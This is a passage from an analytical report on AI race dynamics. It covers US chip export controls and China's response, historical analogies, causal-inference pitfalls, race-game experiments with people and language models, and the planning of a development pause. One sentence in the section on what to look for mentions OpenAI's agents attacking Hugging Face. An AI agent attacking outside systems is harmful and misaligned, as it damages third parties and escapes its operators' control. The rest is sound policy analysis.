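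Chinese companies also got computing power in ways the rules banned or did not cover. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes a US indictment alleging that smugglers used hair dryers to move serial-number labels onto dummy servers, to hide that the real ones had gone to China. Other companies rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which controls on shipping chips do not prevent, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) points out. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that capacity rented abroad could make up a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

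The scale of smuggling is more uncertain. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said he had found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. If he is right, the ban had not kept the best chips away from China's leading developers. But his claim does not establish how many chips they used, or whether they smuggled or rented them.

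On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at both routes. It requires companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to get US licences for advanced chips, and restricts data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China (Associated Press, *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access*, 2026). The administration was divided over the rule. dpa-AFX reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had drafted it, and that the Treasury secretary had accused the Commerce Department of holding up stricter controls. China called the rule economic coercion and promised unspecified countermeasures.

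If the rule ended all remote access, China would lose about a quarter of its computing power, according to the Institute for Progress estimate. If its remaining computing power grew 60 percent a year, China would make up the loss in about seven months. The rule would then need to last longer than that, or take effect close to the decisive period, to make much difference.

### How good are China's own chips?

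Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. In September 2026 the company moved the launch of its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that further generations should follow in 2028 and 2029, each with roughly twice the computing power of the last. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models.

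Each Ascend chip is still much weaker than Nvidia's best. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting many of them, and plans clusters of up to 100,000 chips. This works better when a task divides easily among chips, but large clusters use a lot of power to communicate between chips. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reports that customers have installed more than 1,000 systems built from an older chip, the Ascend 910C.

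Huawei also thinks that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that the company gave no sales figures and nobody has independently checked the claim. Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that Chinese companies will hold 86 percent of the country's AI chip market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025.

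A growing market share is weak evidence that domestic supply is catching up. In the worked example, domestic manufacturers have the entire market on the first day of the controls, when the rival has lost 90 percent of its chips. It is more relevant to compare the computing power China has with what it would have had without the controls. Huawei's figures for systems and launch dates don't show total output, so they aren't enough to make this comparison. They also don't measure the gap with the United States.

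Chinese models can be nearly as good as American ones even if China has far fewer chips, because Chinese developers also copy American methods and train on American models' outputs. A shortage of chips could slow them more if American companies kept more of their work private, or if the main use of computing power became running AI systems that do research.

### Have the controls preserved the American lead?

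Chinese developers' behaviour is good evidence that the controls still hold them back. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and other leading laboratories rely largely on Nvidia chips for training. If they could buy enough suitable chips at home, they would have little reason to rent computers in Malaysia and even less to deal with smugglers.

Kiến Thức reports that Huawei has no plans for large-scale exports because it cannot meet domestic demand. Supply is short partly because Chinese manufacturers cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. They have to use older machines and try to increase density in other ways, such as stacking circuits in layers.

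Huawei's planned improvements may also be too slow for China to catch up. Suppose that without controls, China's supply would have grown 3.3-fold a year, the same rate as AI computing capacity worldwide. Even if each chip doubled in power every year, Chinese manufacturers would have to make 65 percent more chips each year to stop the shortfall from widening in proportional terms. While AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell to American companies the chips it cannot sell to Chinese ones, which may widen the gap further.

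Export controls on individual companies clearly harm them. The US *Entity List* names foreign firms that need licences to receive American technology. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, compare listed and unlisted firms between 2012 and 2024, using differences in when the government added firms to the list. They find that listing reduces a firm's revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and assets by 36 percent, but on average does not drive firms out of business.

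However, the study measures effects on the listed firms, whose losses may exceed those of Chinese industry as a whole. If a listed firm moves work to a new affiliate or loses orders to another Chinese company, its revenue falls but China keeps the production. Albertson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not track new affiliates. Their sample also extends well beyond AI.

The best evidence that controls encourage innovation comes from an older policy, the 2007 US restrictions on exports to China of certain products with both civilian and military uses. After a review, officials had removed 18 of 77 product categories from the draft list. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the removed ones.

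The first group's imports of controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5 percent of their earlier average, and from the whole world by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. Compared with the second group, these firms increased research spending by 49.1 percent and patent applications by 41.3 percent. Chinese companies that supplied the controlled products more than quadrupled their applications for related patents. The response came mainly from non-state firms, which suggests it was more than a government campaign.

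Officials had removed products partly because they had less military value or were available elsewhere, so the two groups in this comparison may have differed in ways that also affected research. Liu and colleagues adjust for firms' earlier growth and patenting, and get similar results with other matching methods. But patents do not show whether the firms could make good substitutes in large numbers, and an advanced AI chip may be much harder to replace than most products on the 2007 list.

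The two studies are compatible, because a firm can shrink and still do more research. If a firm's revenue falls by 58 percent while its research spending stays the same, the share of revenue spent on research becomes about 2.4 times as large. Some other studies of the Entity List report a rise in that share, but it can rise without any extra research.

Critics of the controls also point to DeepSeek, whose engineers learned to get more from limited hardware. But their methods can benefit the leader too. Suppose an American laboratory has 100,000 chips and a Chinese one has 20,000, and the Chinese laboratory finds a way to make each chip three times as productive. Its chips now do the work of 60,000. If it publishes the method and the American laboratory adopts it, the American chips do the work of 300,000, and the ratio is again five to one.

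Another worry is that export controls deprive American chip companies of income they would have spent on research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies who warn that lost sales reduce research budgets, but it also cites another analysis from the same think tank that found no harm to innovation across thirty firms.

The evidence up to late 2026 fits what we would expect before the crossover. Chinese developers still want more and better foreign chips than they can get, while Chinese manufacturers are expanding into the market that the controls opened for them. Supporters of the controls mostly cite the current shortage and critics the growth, so both can be right about the facts. Their deeper disagreement is about whether the decisive period will arrive before the growth makes up for the shortage.

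### Why a shortage of chips can favour open weights

Publishing an efficient model gives away part of the developer's advantage, yet many leading Chinese developers release their models' weights. One reason may be that a developer with few chips has less income to lose by doing so.

Suppose ten million people would each pay $10 a year to use a laboratory's model, but the laboratory has only enough chips to serve one million of them, so it earns $10 million a year. If it publishes the weights and half of the ten million run the model on other computers, five million people still want to pay, and the laboratory still earns $10 million. A laboratory with enough chips to serve all ten million would lose half of its $100 million annual revenue by publishing.

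The developer also benefits from open release, because outsiders adapt the model to new tasks and write software for it. Jin and colleagues find that the best adapted versions of open-weight models repeatedly matched or beat the official releases on standard tests, with the largest gains among small models. Open release also lets Chinese companies run capable models without depending on a foreign service that the US government could cut off.

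Jin and colleagues look for signs of this response on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They count how often programmers copied, or "forked", projects related to language models in the five weeks around four US policy events between 2022 and 2024. Three were export controls and the fourth was the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chipmaking. Copying rose by an average of 0.143 forks per project per week among programmers the researchers classed as Chinese, and by 0.012 among those they classed as American. The difference was greatest around controls on computing power.

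The classification is crude because it relies on the hour when someone made the copy. GitHub records universal time, so the study's "Chinese" hours also cover most of the European working day. Forks also show programmers using open projects, not laboratories deciding to release models because they lack chips. The study also finds more Chinese papers on efficient AI, relative to American ones, after the 2022 controls. But it compares numbers of papers, so a general increase in Chinese AI research could account for some of the rise.

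A shortage of chips is unlikely to be the whole explanation for open releases. China's government was already encouraging open innovation in its 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy, before the chip controls, and Meta released its Llama models even though no such controls limited its chip supply. The shortage may have been the deciding factor for some companies, such as Z.ai and Moonshot, which moved from a mixed approach towards more open releases.

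Export controls restrict a rival's access to chips, but to the extent that they encourage it to release its models openly, they also give many more people access to those models. This weakens a common reason for restricting chips, which is to keep dangerous capabilities in few hands. Open release could also lead to further controls. Singh reports that Chinese developers now worry that Washington will restrict or ban their open models.

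### What happened with satellites

In 1999 the United States moved commercial satellites back under its strict arms export rules (ITAR). Members of Congress feared that American companies investigating failed satellite launches had helped China improve its missiles. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) cites a trade association's estimate that the American share of the world market fell from 75 to 45 percent in less than two years.

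European manufacturers seemed to benefit. The French company Alcatel advertised an "ITAR-free" satellite built without American parts, and The Space Review reports that its market share doubled from about 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004. The case became a standard warning that export controls create competitors.

In *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*, Hoffner (2020) argues that the warning exaggerates what happened. In the figures he discusses, the American share of satellite revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–1998 to 41 percent in 2002–2005, but it had largely recovered by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, while the strict rules still applied. These figures count a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the order. The first ITAR-free satellite was launched only in April 2005, so sales of such satellites can explain little of the fall.

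Orders would show an effect sooner. American manufacturers won 38 percent of contracts in the first seven months of 2000, according to Satellite Today (2000). But a few large orders can change the share over so short a period, and the industry's world revenue had fallen from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999. The State Department partly blamed stronger competition and technical faults in American satellites, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says*.

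Estimates of the damage also vary widely. A government survey found $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, equal to 17 percent of American foreign sales but only about 1 percent of total space revenue. An industry association put the loss from 1999 to 2009 at $20.8 billion. Both estimates relied on companies or groups that wanted looser rules. The ITAR-free satellites sold as a substitute were also less independent of American parts than advertised. Hoffner recounts that US investigators found American parts in the most profitable ITAR-free satellite, that the suppliers had failed to get export licences for them, and that the satellite's maker had abandoned the line by 2013.

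Satellite buyers could turn to established European companies, but buyers of AI chips in Malaysia or Brazil have fewer alternatives while Huawei cannot meet demand in China. The satellite case therefore suggests a danger that may grow if Huawei gains enough capacity to reliably supply customers tired of American licences.

### What happened with rare earths

China has also restricted exports of materials that other countries need. In 2009 it mined about 98 percent of the world's supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in small quantities in magnets, batteries and catalysts. It cut its export quota for the second half of 2010 by 72 percent. Prices rose 10- to 45-fold and stayed high for about five years, until China lifted the quotas after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

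In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) study how industries responded between 2002 and 2018. They measure each industry's exposure by how much of each metal it needs and how hard the metal is to replace. They compare more and less exposed industries in the same region, before and after 2010, using only patents for replacing rare earths or using them more efficiently.

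Outside China, an industry with exposure one standard deviation above average had 7.4 percent more of these patents after the restrictions. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, which would make them about 3 percent larger after eight years. The study finds no clear increase in these patents or in export growth in China, where manufacturers still had plentiful rare earths.

New mines contributed much less at first. Opening them took years, and the reopened Mountain Pass mine in California soon closed again when its owner went bankrupt. For AI, this suggests that better methods may ease a shortage sooner than new chip factories do. The analogy is limited because a motor may contain only a small amount of rare earths, which designers can sometimes remove, while large AI models need enormous amounts of computation.

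The results compare industries with one another, so they do not prove that the restrictions helped foreign economies as a whole. In the economic model that Alfaro and colleagues fit to the data, other countries lose considerably while technology stays fixed, but innovation later removes almost all of the losses. This resembles the early loss and later recovery in the chip example, but without the overtaking. China also remains dominant, with about 90 percent of the world's rare earth processing, and it restricted exports of some rare earths again in April 2025.

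### How much would have happened without the controls?

The Chinese government made technological self-reliance a national goal in its five-year plan for 2016–2020, before the chip controls of 2022, so some of Huawei's growth would have happened anyway. Similarly, Hoffner notes that Europe and China were developing their own satellite industries and navigation systems regardless of American rules.

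This matters for the crossover calculation, because controls can help a rival only through the growth they cause. Suppose the rival's imports would grow 30 percent a year without controls. If industrial policy would have made domestic output grow 50 percent a year anyway, and controls raise this to 60 percent, the rival's chip supply with controls overtakes its supply without them after about 13 years. If domestic output would have grown 60 percent a year anyway, supply with controls never overtakes, because the rival makes the same number of chips in either case and also has imports if there are no controls.

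Critics who attribute all of China's progress since 2022 to the controls therefore overstate how far the controls backfired. But industrial policy cannot easily make a demanding customer choose an inferior product. Huawei now gets orders and engineers' feedback on its chips from companies like DeepSeek, partly because those companies cannot freely buy Nvidia's. The controls probably contributed more to these orders and feedback than to Huawei's subsidies.

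A ban on chip sales gives Chinese manufacturers a larger market, while a ban on lithography machines limits how fast they can fill it. If the lithography ban lowers domestic output growth from 60 to 45 percent in the original example, the crossover moves from 11 years to 21. But that ban also gives Chinese toolmakers a protected market, so the same feedback starts again one step back in the supply chain.

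## How can anyone tell that the strategy caused the change?

China's chip industry grew after the United States imposed export controls in 2022, but it had been growing before that too. Any supposed effect of a strategy on the regime may likewise have begun before the strategy did, because governments restrict exports to rivals that are already investing, and companies race because they expect a race. To find out what a strategy did, an analyst has to estimate what would have happened without it.

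### How a common cause can look like feedback

A diagram of the possible causes has four boxes: a technical breakthrough, country A's AI budget, country B's AI budget and B's earlier plans. Arrows run from the breakthrough to both budgets, because good news about AI makes both countries spend more. An arrow from B's earlier plans to its budget represents the trend. The disputed arrow, from A's budget to B's, represents feedback.

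Suppose that breakthroughs come in half of all years. Each country raises its budget with a probability of 80 percent after a breakthrough and 20 percent otherwise, and neither reacts to the other. In years when A raises its budget, B does so 68 percent of the time. In years when A doesn't, B does so only 32 percent of the time. A's decision seems to more than double the chance that B will raise its budget, even though it has no effect on B. If the analyst looks only at breakthrough years, the apparent effect disappears, because B then raises its budget 80 percent of the time whatever A does.

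The order of events doesn't show whether the strategy caused the change either. If B's parliament takes a year longer than A's to pass a budget, B will always seem to follow A. And if B expects A to race and spends first, B's response comes before A's action.

Feedback can also look like a trend. Suppose two countries each start with a budget of 100 and raise it every year by 20 percent of what the other spent the year before. Both budgets grow 20 percent a year and reach 619 after ten years. Two countries that ignored each other and grew their budgets 20 percent a year would produce the same figures, so no amount of past data could distinguish the two cases.

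The difference appears only if one country departs from the pattern. If A freezes its budget at 100, a rival that ignores A reaches 619 after ten years, while one that reacts to A reaches 300. But the two rivals' budgets are the same after one year, and the reacting rival's is only 3 percent lower after two years and 20 percent lower after five. A government that tried restraint for a year and saw no response could wrongly conclude that its rival wasn't reacting.

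### What a comparison group leaves out

When a policy affects some firms but not similar ones, researchers can use the unaffected firms to estimate what would have happened without the policy. Liu and colleagues used this method for the 2007 US export restrictions, when officials removed some products from the list. Suppose research spending rises from 100 to 160 at firms that relied on restricted products and from 100 to 130 at the others. If spending would otherwise have grown equally in both groups, the restrictions added 30.

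But suppose the government responded to the restrictions by subsidising every firm, and the subsidies account for 20 of the 30 points by which the second group grew. The restrictions then raised spending by 50 points at the first group and 20 at the second. The comparison still gives 30, because it subtracts any effect the two groups share and leaves only the extra effect on the exposed firms.

This is a serious limitation for AI strategy, because a national crash programme in response to a rival would reach every firm. Comparing countries instead of firms would avoid the problem, but very few countries are close to the frontier of AI.

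### A build-up against an imaginary lead

Some historical cases involve whole countries responding to each other, but they lack a comparison group. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The fear grew after the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that in late 1957 the US Air Force expected the Soviets to have 500 ICBMs by 1960, and the CIA expected 100. The Soviets had deployed two by the end of 1960.

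The error arose partly because analysts estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build, and others compared this with how many the United States planned to build. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The high estimates also suited the Air Force, and John F. Kennedy used them in his 1960 presidential campaign.

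The United States went on to build a very large missile force, but the dates make it hard to blame the false estimate alone. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, recalled in the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that within three or four weeks of taking office in early 1961, he found that the gap was in America's favour. Later that year, his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended a force that would include 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 656 submarine-launched Polaris missiles by 1967. His 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence* gave the same two totals for the force the country had built.

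McNamara still had reasons to worry in 1961. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, satellites did not definitively prove until late that year that there was no large hidden Soviet force. The memorandum's list of targets for 1967 allowed for 400 to 1,100 protected Soviet missile sites, although McNamara had no evidence that the Soviets were protecting any. He was also resisting pressure from the Air Force for more missiles, including its request for 2,600 Minuteman missiles.

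Historians therefore attribute the build-up only partly to the misjudgment. Desmond Ball's *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) examines intelligence about Soviet forces alongside strategic policy, alternative weapons and the pressures on Kennedy. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* notes that the Minuteman and Polaris programmes began before Sputnik and received more money after it. Sputnik resembles the breakthrough in the diagram because it made people believe in a gap and, as a real Soviet achievement, also gave the United States reason to spend more. The false estimate probably made the build-up faster and harder to cut back, but nobody can say how many missiles the country would have built without it.

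The alarm over an imaginary Soviet lead had a clearer effect in Europe. The same article cites the historian Philip Nash's view that the Sputnik launches led the United States to place 105 intermediate-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey to reassure its allies. The article calls this a crucial step towards the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended partly because the United States secretly agreed to remove the missiles from Turkey.

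Correcting the estimate did not make everyone more cautious. The American Prospect (1994) reports that in July 1961 military and intelligence leaders gave Kennedy an assessment of pre-emptive nuclear strike plans that relied on the growing American lead.

It is harder to establish whether the American build-up drove the later Soviet one. McNamara wrote in his 1961 memorandum that future Soviet numbers "will be influenced by our own decisions". In the mid-1960s, his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* reported that the Soviets were deploying one type of missile about 20 percent faster than their previous maximum. He now expected them to have 600 to 700 launchers in fiscal year 1968, up from an earlier estimate of 514 to 582. A Soviet response to the American build-up would produce this sequence, but so would a Soviet programme that had been slow to start.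 No one could observe what the Soviets would have built if the American force had been smaller.

In a speech recorded in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), McNamara described a "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon". He expected a heavy American missile defence to lead the Soviets to build more missiles. He also argued that security requires planning for the worst plausible case. If both sides plan this way, they create a security dilemma.

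### Racing in the laboratory

Researchers can run a laboratory race many times and choose what differs between the runs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports on a game in which pairs of online participants played rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. The table shows what a player earned in a round.

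| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But winners, unlike losers, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

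These rules make a narrow lead very valuable. In a nine-round race against a rival that always chooses Safe, a player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 points. Choosing Unsafe once would win the race. Even with the 90 percent maximum, the chance of a setback would be only 10 percent, so the expected payoff would be about 99 points.

The 338 people in the main analysis chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time in the 10 percent group and 56 percent of the time in each of the other two. The data did not support either of the predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han made in advance. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often with a 90 percent maximum than with a 60 percent one, and they expected attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to affect how people played.

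The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their rivals. The odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step a player was ahead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a larger lead was instead associated with higher estimated odds of choosing Unsafe.

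The experiment also doesn't show that falling behind causes unsafe choices. The researchers set the maximum risk, but the players' own decisions determined who was ahead. A player who likes Unsafe gets ahead by choosing it, and may provoke a rival into choosing it too. When the player chooses Unsafe again, the rival's choice can seem to be the reason. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting the results as causal. A follow-up could test the effect by giving randomly chosen players a head start, or by pairing people with a computer that follows a fixed script.

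Even the comparison between risk groups is imperfect. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results. More than two thirds of its members were South African, compared with less than a quarter of the 60 percent group. After adjustment for nationality and other traits, the difference in Unsafe choices between the two groups was not statistically significant.

In the game, a setback hurts only the winner, whereas losing control of an advanced AI system could harm everyone. Players also could not negotiate or inspect each other's work. The results make it more plausible that people in a race react to their rivals, but they can't show how strongly governments would.

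### Role-playing exercises and simulated players

Simulation games bring back some of the politics. In Intelligence Rising, for example, teams playing governments and AI companies negotiate while the technology advances. These games can reveal responses that their organisers had not considered, or show how players who all dislike a race can still end up in one. But the designers decide how quickly AI improves and what each move achieves, so a fast takeoff in the game reflects their assumptions.

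Organisers could use these games to test one cause at a time, for example by telling only a random half of the groups that a rival is close behind. But if this warning raised the share of games that end in a race from 50 to 70 percent, they would need about 90 games with the warning and 90 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual significance level. Few organisers can gather that many groups of experts.

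Language models could play thousands of games cheaply, but they may be poor substitutes for people. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues compared seven models with the participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. The next table shows how often each chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
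| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

The models were extreme in both directions, so the choice of model could determine whether a simulated exercise ends in a race. Each model also tended to play the same way from game to game. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among people, but 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three mostly safe ones. A hundred games between copies of one model therefore provide much less information than a hundred games between different people. A model can also come close to the human average without playing like people. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human rate, but about half of its games matched none of the eleven patterns.

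Models chose Unsafe 51 to 98 percentage points more often when the prompt described a company's executive as highly risk-seeking instead of very cautious. People's measured attitudes to risk, by contrast, were almost unrelated to their play. An exercise that tells a model to act as a hawkish defence minister may therefore show little beyond the effect of that instruction.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When it was given a risk-seeking description, the pattern reversed, with 50 percent when last and 63 percent when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect that this happened because players who often choose Unsafe are more likely to become leaders. The same confusion of cause and effect affects the human results.

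It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers report a detailed test only for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. The seven models in the comparison may do better. Organisers who use language models to study strategy should first check that the models can follow the game, then vary the model and the wording to see whether the result holds.

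### Asking forecasters what would happen

Forecasters can consider strategies that nobody has tried. An organiser might ask them for the chance of a short lead if the United States races and the chance if it paces, then treat the difference as the effect of racing. But the difference may not be the effect of racing, even if the forecasts are perfect. In the breakthrough example, an accurate forecaster would give B a much higher chance of raising its budget if A does. A's decision has no effect on B, but the forecaster can infer from it whether a breakthrough is likely to have happened.

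A better question gives a reason for the decision that is unrelated to the rival. For instance, the organiser could ask what B would do if a court ordered A's laboratories to pause for six months. The forecaster then can't take the pause as a sign that progress has slowed or that A has discovered a danger.

Organisers can also score only the forecast for the strategy that the government chooses. If the United States races, nobody finds out whether the forecast for pacing was right. Forecasters can build a track record on smaller decisions that governments and companies make often, but success with those may not carry over to a choice that a government makes once.

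### What to look for, and when

The most informative events are changes of strategy with causes unrelated to the rival, such as a court order or a fire at a data centre. OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 is less useful, because its agents' attack on Hugging Face could have alarmed other developers even without the pause. Analysts should record in advance what they expect to see if the strategy influences the rival, and what they expect if an existing trend continues. They should time the rival's response from the day it learned of the change in strategy, which may be earlier than the day the change took effect.

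Anyone measuring the change in the lead first has to subtract the part that the pause causes automatically. If a leader six months ahead stops for six weeks and the follower keeps its pace, the lead falls to four and a half months without any response from the follower. A fall to three months would suggest that the follower had sped up, and a fall to only five and a half months would suggest that it had slowed down. A response could appear in hiring and chip orders within weeks or months, but it might take a year to appear in new models, because developers will already have started training the next ones. If copying the leader matters to followers' progress, those that train on its outputs should slow more than those that don't.

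Takeoff speed can't be measured before takeoff, but analysts could test for the overhang earlier, after a long pause. If the pause stored up growth, training runs should grow faster than their old rate once it ends, probably for about a year, and then return to that rate. If it didn't, they should resume the old rate at once from a lower level. To test the effect of racing, analysts could check whether AI-led research speeds up more at developers that add more chips. Any speedup might be visible within months of a data centre opening, though that would be a year or more after the developer decided to build it.

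Researchers need to measure the offense–defense balance at least twice after a model's release, because attackers may act within days while repairs take months or years. Measuring only after one month could make the release look worse for defense than it turns out to be. If the release caused a rise in attacks, the rise should begin after it and be largest in the kinds of system where the model is good at finding flaws. If attackers were becoming more skilled anyway, attacks should already have been rising before the release, and across many kinds of system.

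Project Glasswing may make it possible to test the effect of restricted access, because its first partners got Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and a second group was due to follow from June. If early access helped defenders, successful attacks on the first group's software should have fallen relative to the second group's from the spring, and that gap should shrink as the second group makes its own repairs. The first group included some of the world's largest technology companies, so analysts would need to compare each group's attacks with its own record from before April.

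## How should a recommendation allow for its own effects?

Advisers usually have to recommend a strategy before anyone has good evidence of how rivals will react. They can still estimate the regime each strategy would create, compare the results, and decide in advance what would change their advice. A simple case shows how much depends on the rival's reaction.

### How long would a pause last?

Suppose again that a leader is six points ahead of a follower that gains one point a month, so its lead is six months. The leader wants to stop improving its models while it finishes a safety method. It plans to resume when its lead has shrunk to three points, or three months at the follower's present speed.

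If the follower keeps that speed, the pause lasts three months. If half of its progress came from spillovers, such as copying the leader's latest products, and these stop at once, it gains only half a point a month and the pause lasts six months. If it instead sees a chance to overtake and works 50 percent faster, the pause lasts two months.

| Follower's response | Points gained a month | Length of the pause | Lead when the leader resumes |
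|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 3 months | 3 months |
| Loses the half of its progress that came from spillovers | 0.5 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Works 50 percent faster | 1.5 | 2 months | 2 months |

The last column assumes that spillovers return when the leader resumes but that the follower's extra effort continues. In the third row, the leader therefore ends up with a shorter lead than it planned. To keep a three-month lead over the faster follower, it would have to pause for only one month and resume while still 4.5 points ahead.

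The two reactions can also occur together. If the follower loses half its monthly progress but does the remaining work 50 percent faster, it gains 0.75 points a month, and the pause lasts four months. Spillovers may take time to run out, because the follower can keep studying what the leader has already released. If they last two more months and then stop, and the follower doesn't work any harder, the pause again lasts four months.

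### From the pause to a recommendation

An adviser to this leader could work through seven steps.

1. Describe the regime expected under each strategy. If the leader keeps working, its lead may stay at about six months, while a pause would reduce it to two or three. The adviser should also ask how many chips the leader would accumulate during the pause, and whether defenders would use the time. Describing only today's regime amounts to assuming that the choice won't affect it.

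2. Include each rival's response. The adviser should state who would react, why, by what means and how soon. A follower that already uses every chip it can get will struggle to work 50 percent faster, but one with spare data centres may not. In this case, the response makes the difference between a pause of two months and one of six.

3. Check whether the advice still holds in the resulting regime. Suppose the adviser's rule is to pause with a lead of more than three months and race with a shorter one. The pause then brings about its own end. That is fine if the safety method is ready, but if it needs four months, the leader goes back to racing with the work unfinished in two of the three rows.

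4. Compare the results of the strategies, including any that failed the last check. A self-consistent strategy may be worse than the alternatives, and the best strategy may need a treaty or a public promise to hold it in place. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 60 percent without a pause, 75 percent if the leader finishes the safety work, and 55 percent if it has to resume before then. If the three responses are equally likely, the pause has a one in three chance of lasting long enough, and its overall chance of a good outcome is about 62 percent.

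5. Ask what happens if many actors follow the same advice. If the follower pauses too, and the next developer is twelve points behind the leader and gains one point a month, both can pause for six months before anyone catches up with the follower. By contrast, if every developer has a close rival, advice to race whenever the lead is short tells all of them to race.

6. Weigh effects that nobody can reverse. The leader can restart its training runs at any time, but that alone won't win back the lead it has used up. If it keeps working and a rival steals a dangerous model, it can't undo that either. So irreversibility may count against either choice, and when two strategies come out as close as 62 and 60 percent, the adviser should look for a smaller first step.

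7. Set signs for revision before starting. After one month, the leader should be 5.5 points ahead if the follower has slowed down, 5 if nothing has changed and 4.5 if the follower has sped up. If the leader can tell these apart, it can continue only in the first case. If resuming after a month gives a 58 percent chance of a good outcome, the plan's overall chance rises to about 64 percent. Choosing the signs in advance also makes it harder for people to reinterpret the evidence in favour of what they already wanted to do.

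The gain in the last step depends on the leader being able to measure a half-point difference. If it can't, it needs other signs, such as the follower's chip orders or hiring.

### Keeping a pause from switching on and off

The leader may also use its three-point threshold to decide when to pause again. Suppose it gains two points a month when it works, twice as fast as the follower. Each month it pauses if it is more than three points ahead and works otherwise. If it starts three points ahead, it works for a month and its lead grows to four, then it pauses for a month and its lead falls back to three. It therefore changes course twelve times a year. If each change takes a week while staff move between projects and engineers restart training runs, the leader loses nearly a quarter of its time.

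Separate thresholds for stopping and restarting reduce this waste. A thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that it doesn't respond to every small change in temperature. If the leader stops when it is six points ahead and restarts when it is three points ahead, it pauses for three months and then works for three. It still spends half its time paused, but it changes course only four times a year. If it needs a four-month pause for a safety project, it should stop at seven points ahead instead of six.

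The distance between the thresholds should be larger than the likely error in measuring the lead. Suppose the leader's true lead stays at about three points, and each monthly estimate is equally likely to be slightly too high or too low. With a single threshold at three points, the leader changes course at about half of its reviews. If it has to appear six points ahead before it pauses again, small errors can't cause a new pause.

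Rivals can exploit a trigger if they know about it. A follower that wants the leader to stay paused can hide its progress so the leader overestimates its lead. The leader could instead restart when the safety work is finished, or earlier only if its lead falls to the threshold before then.

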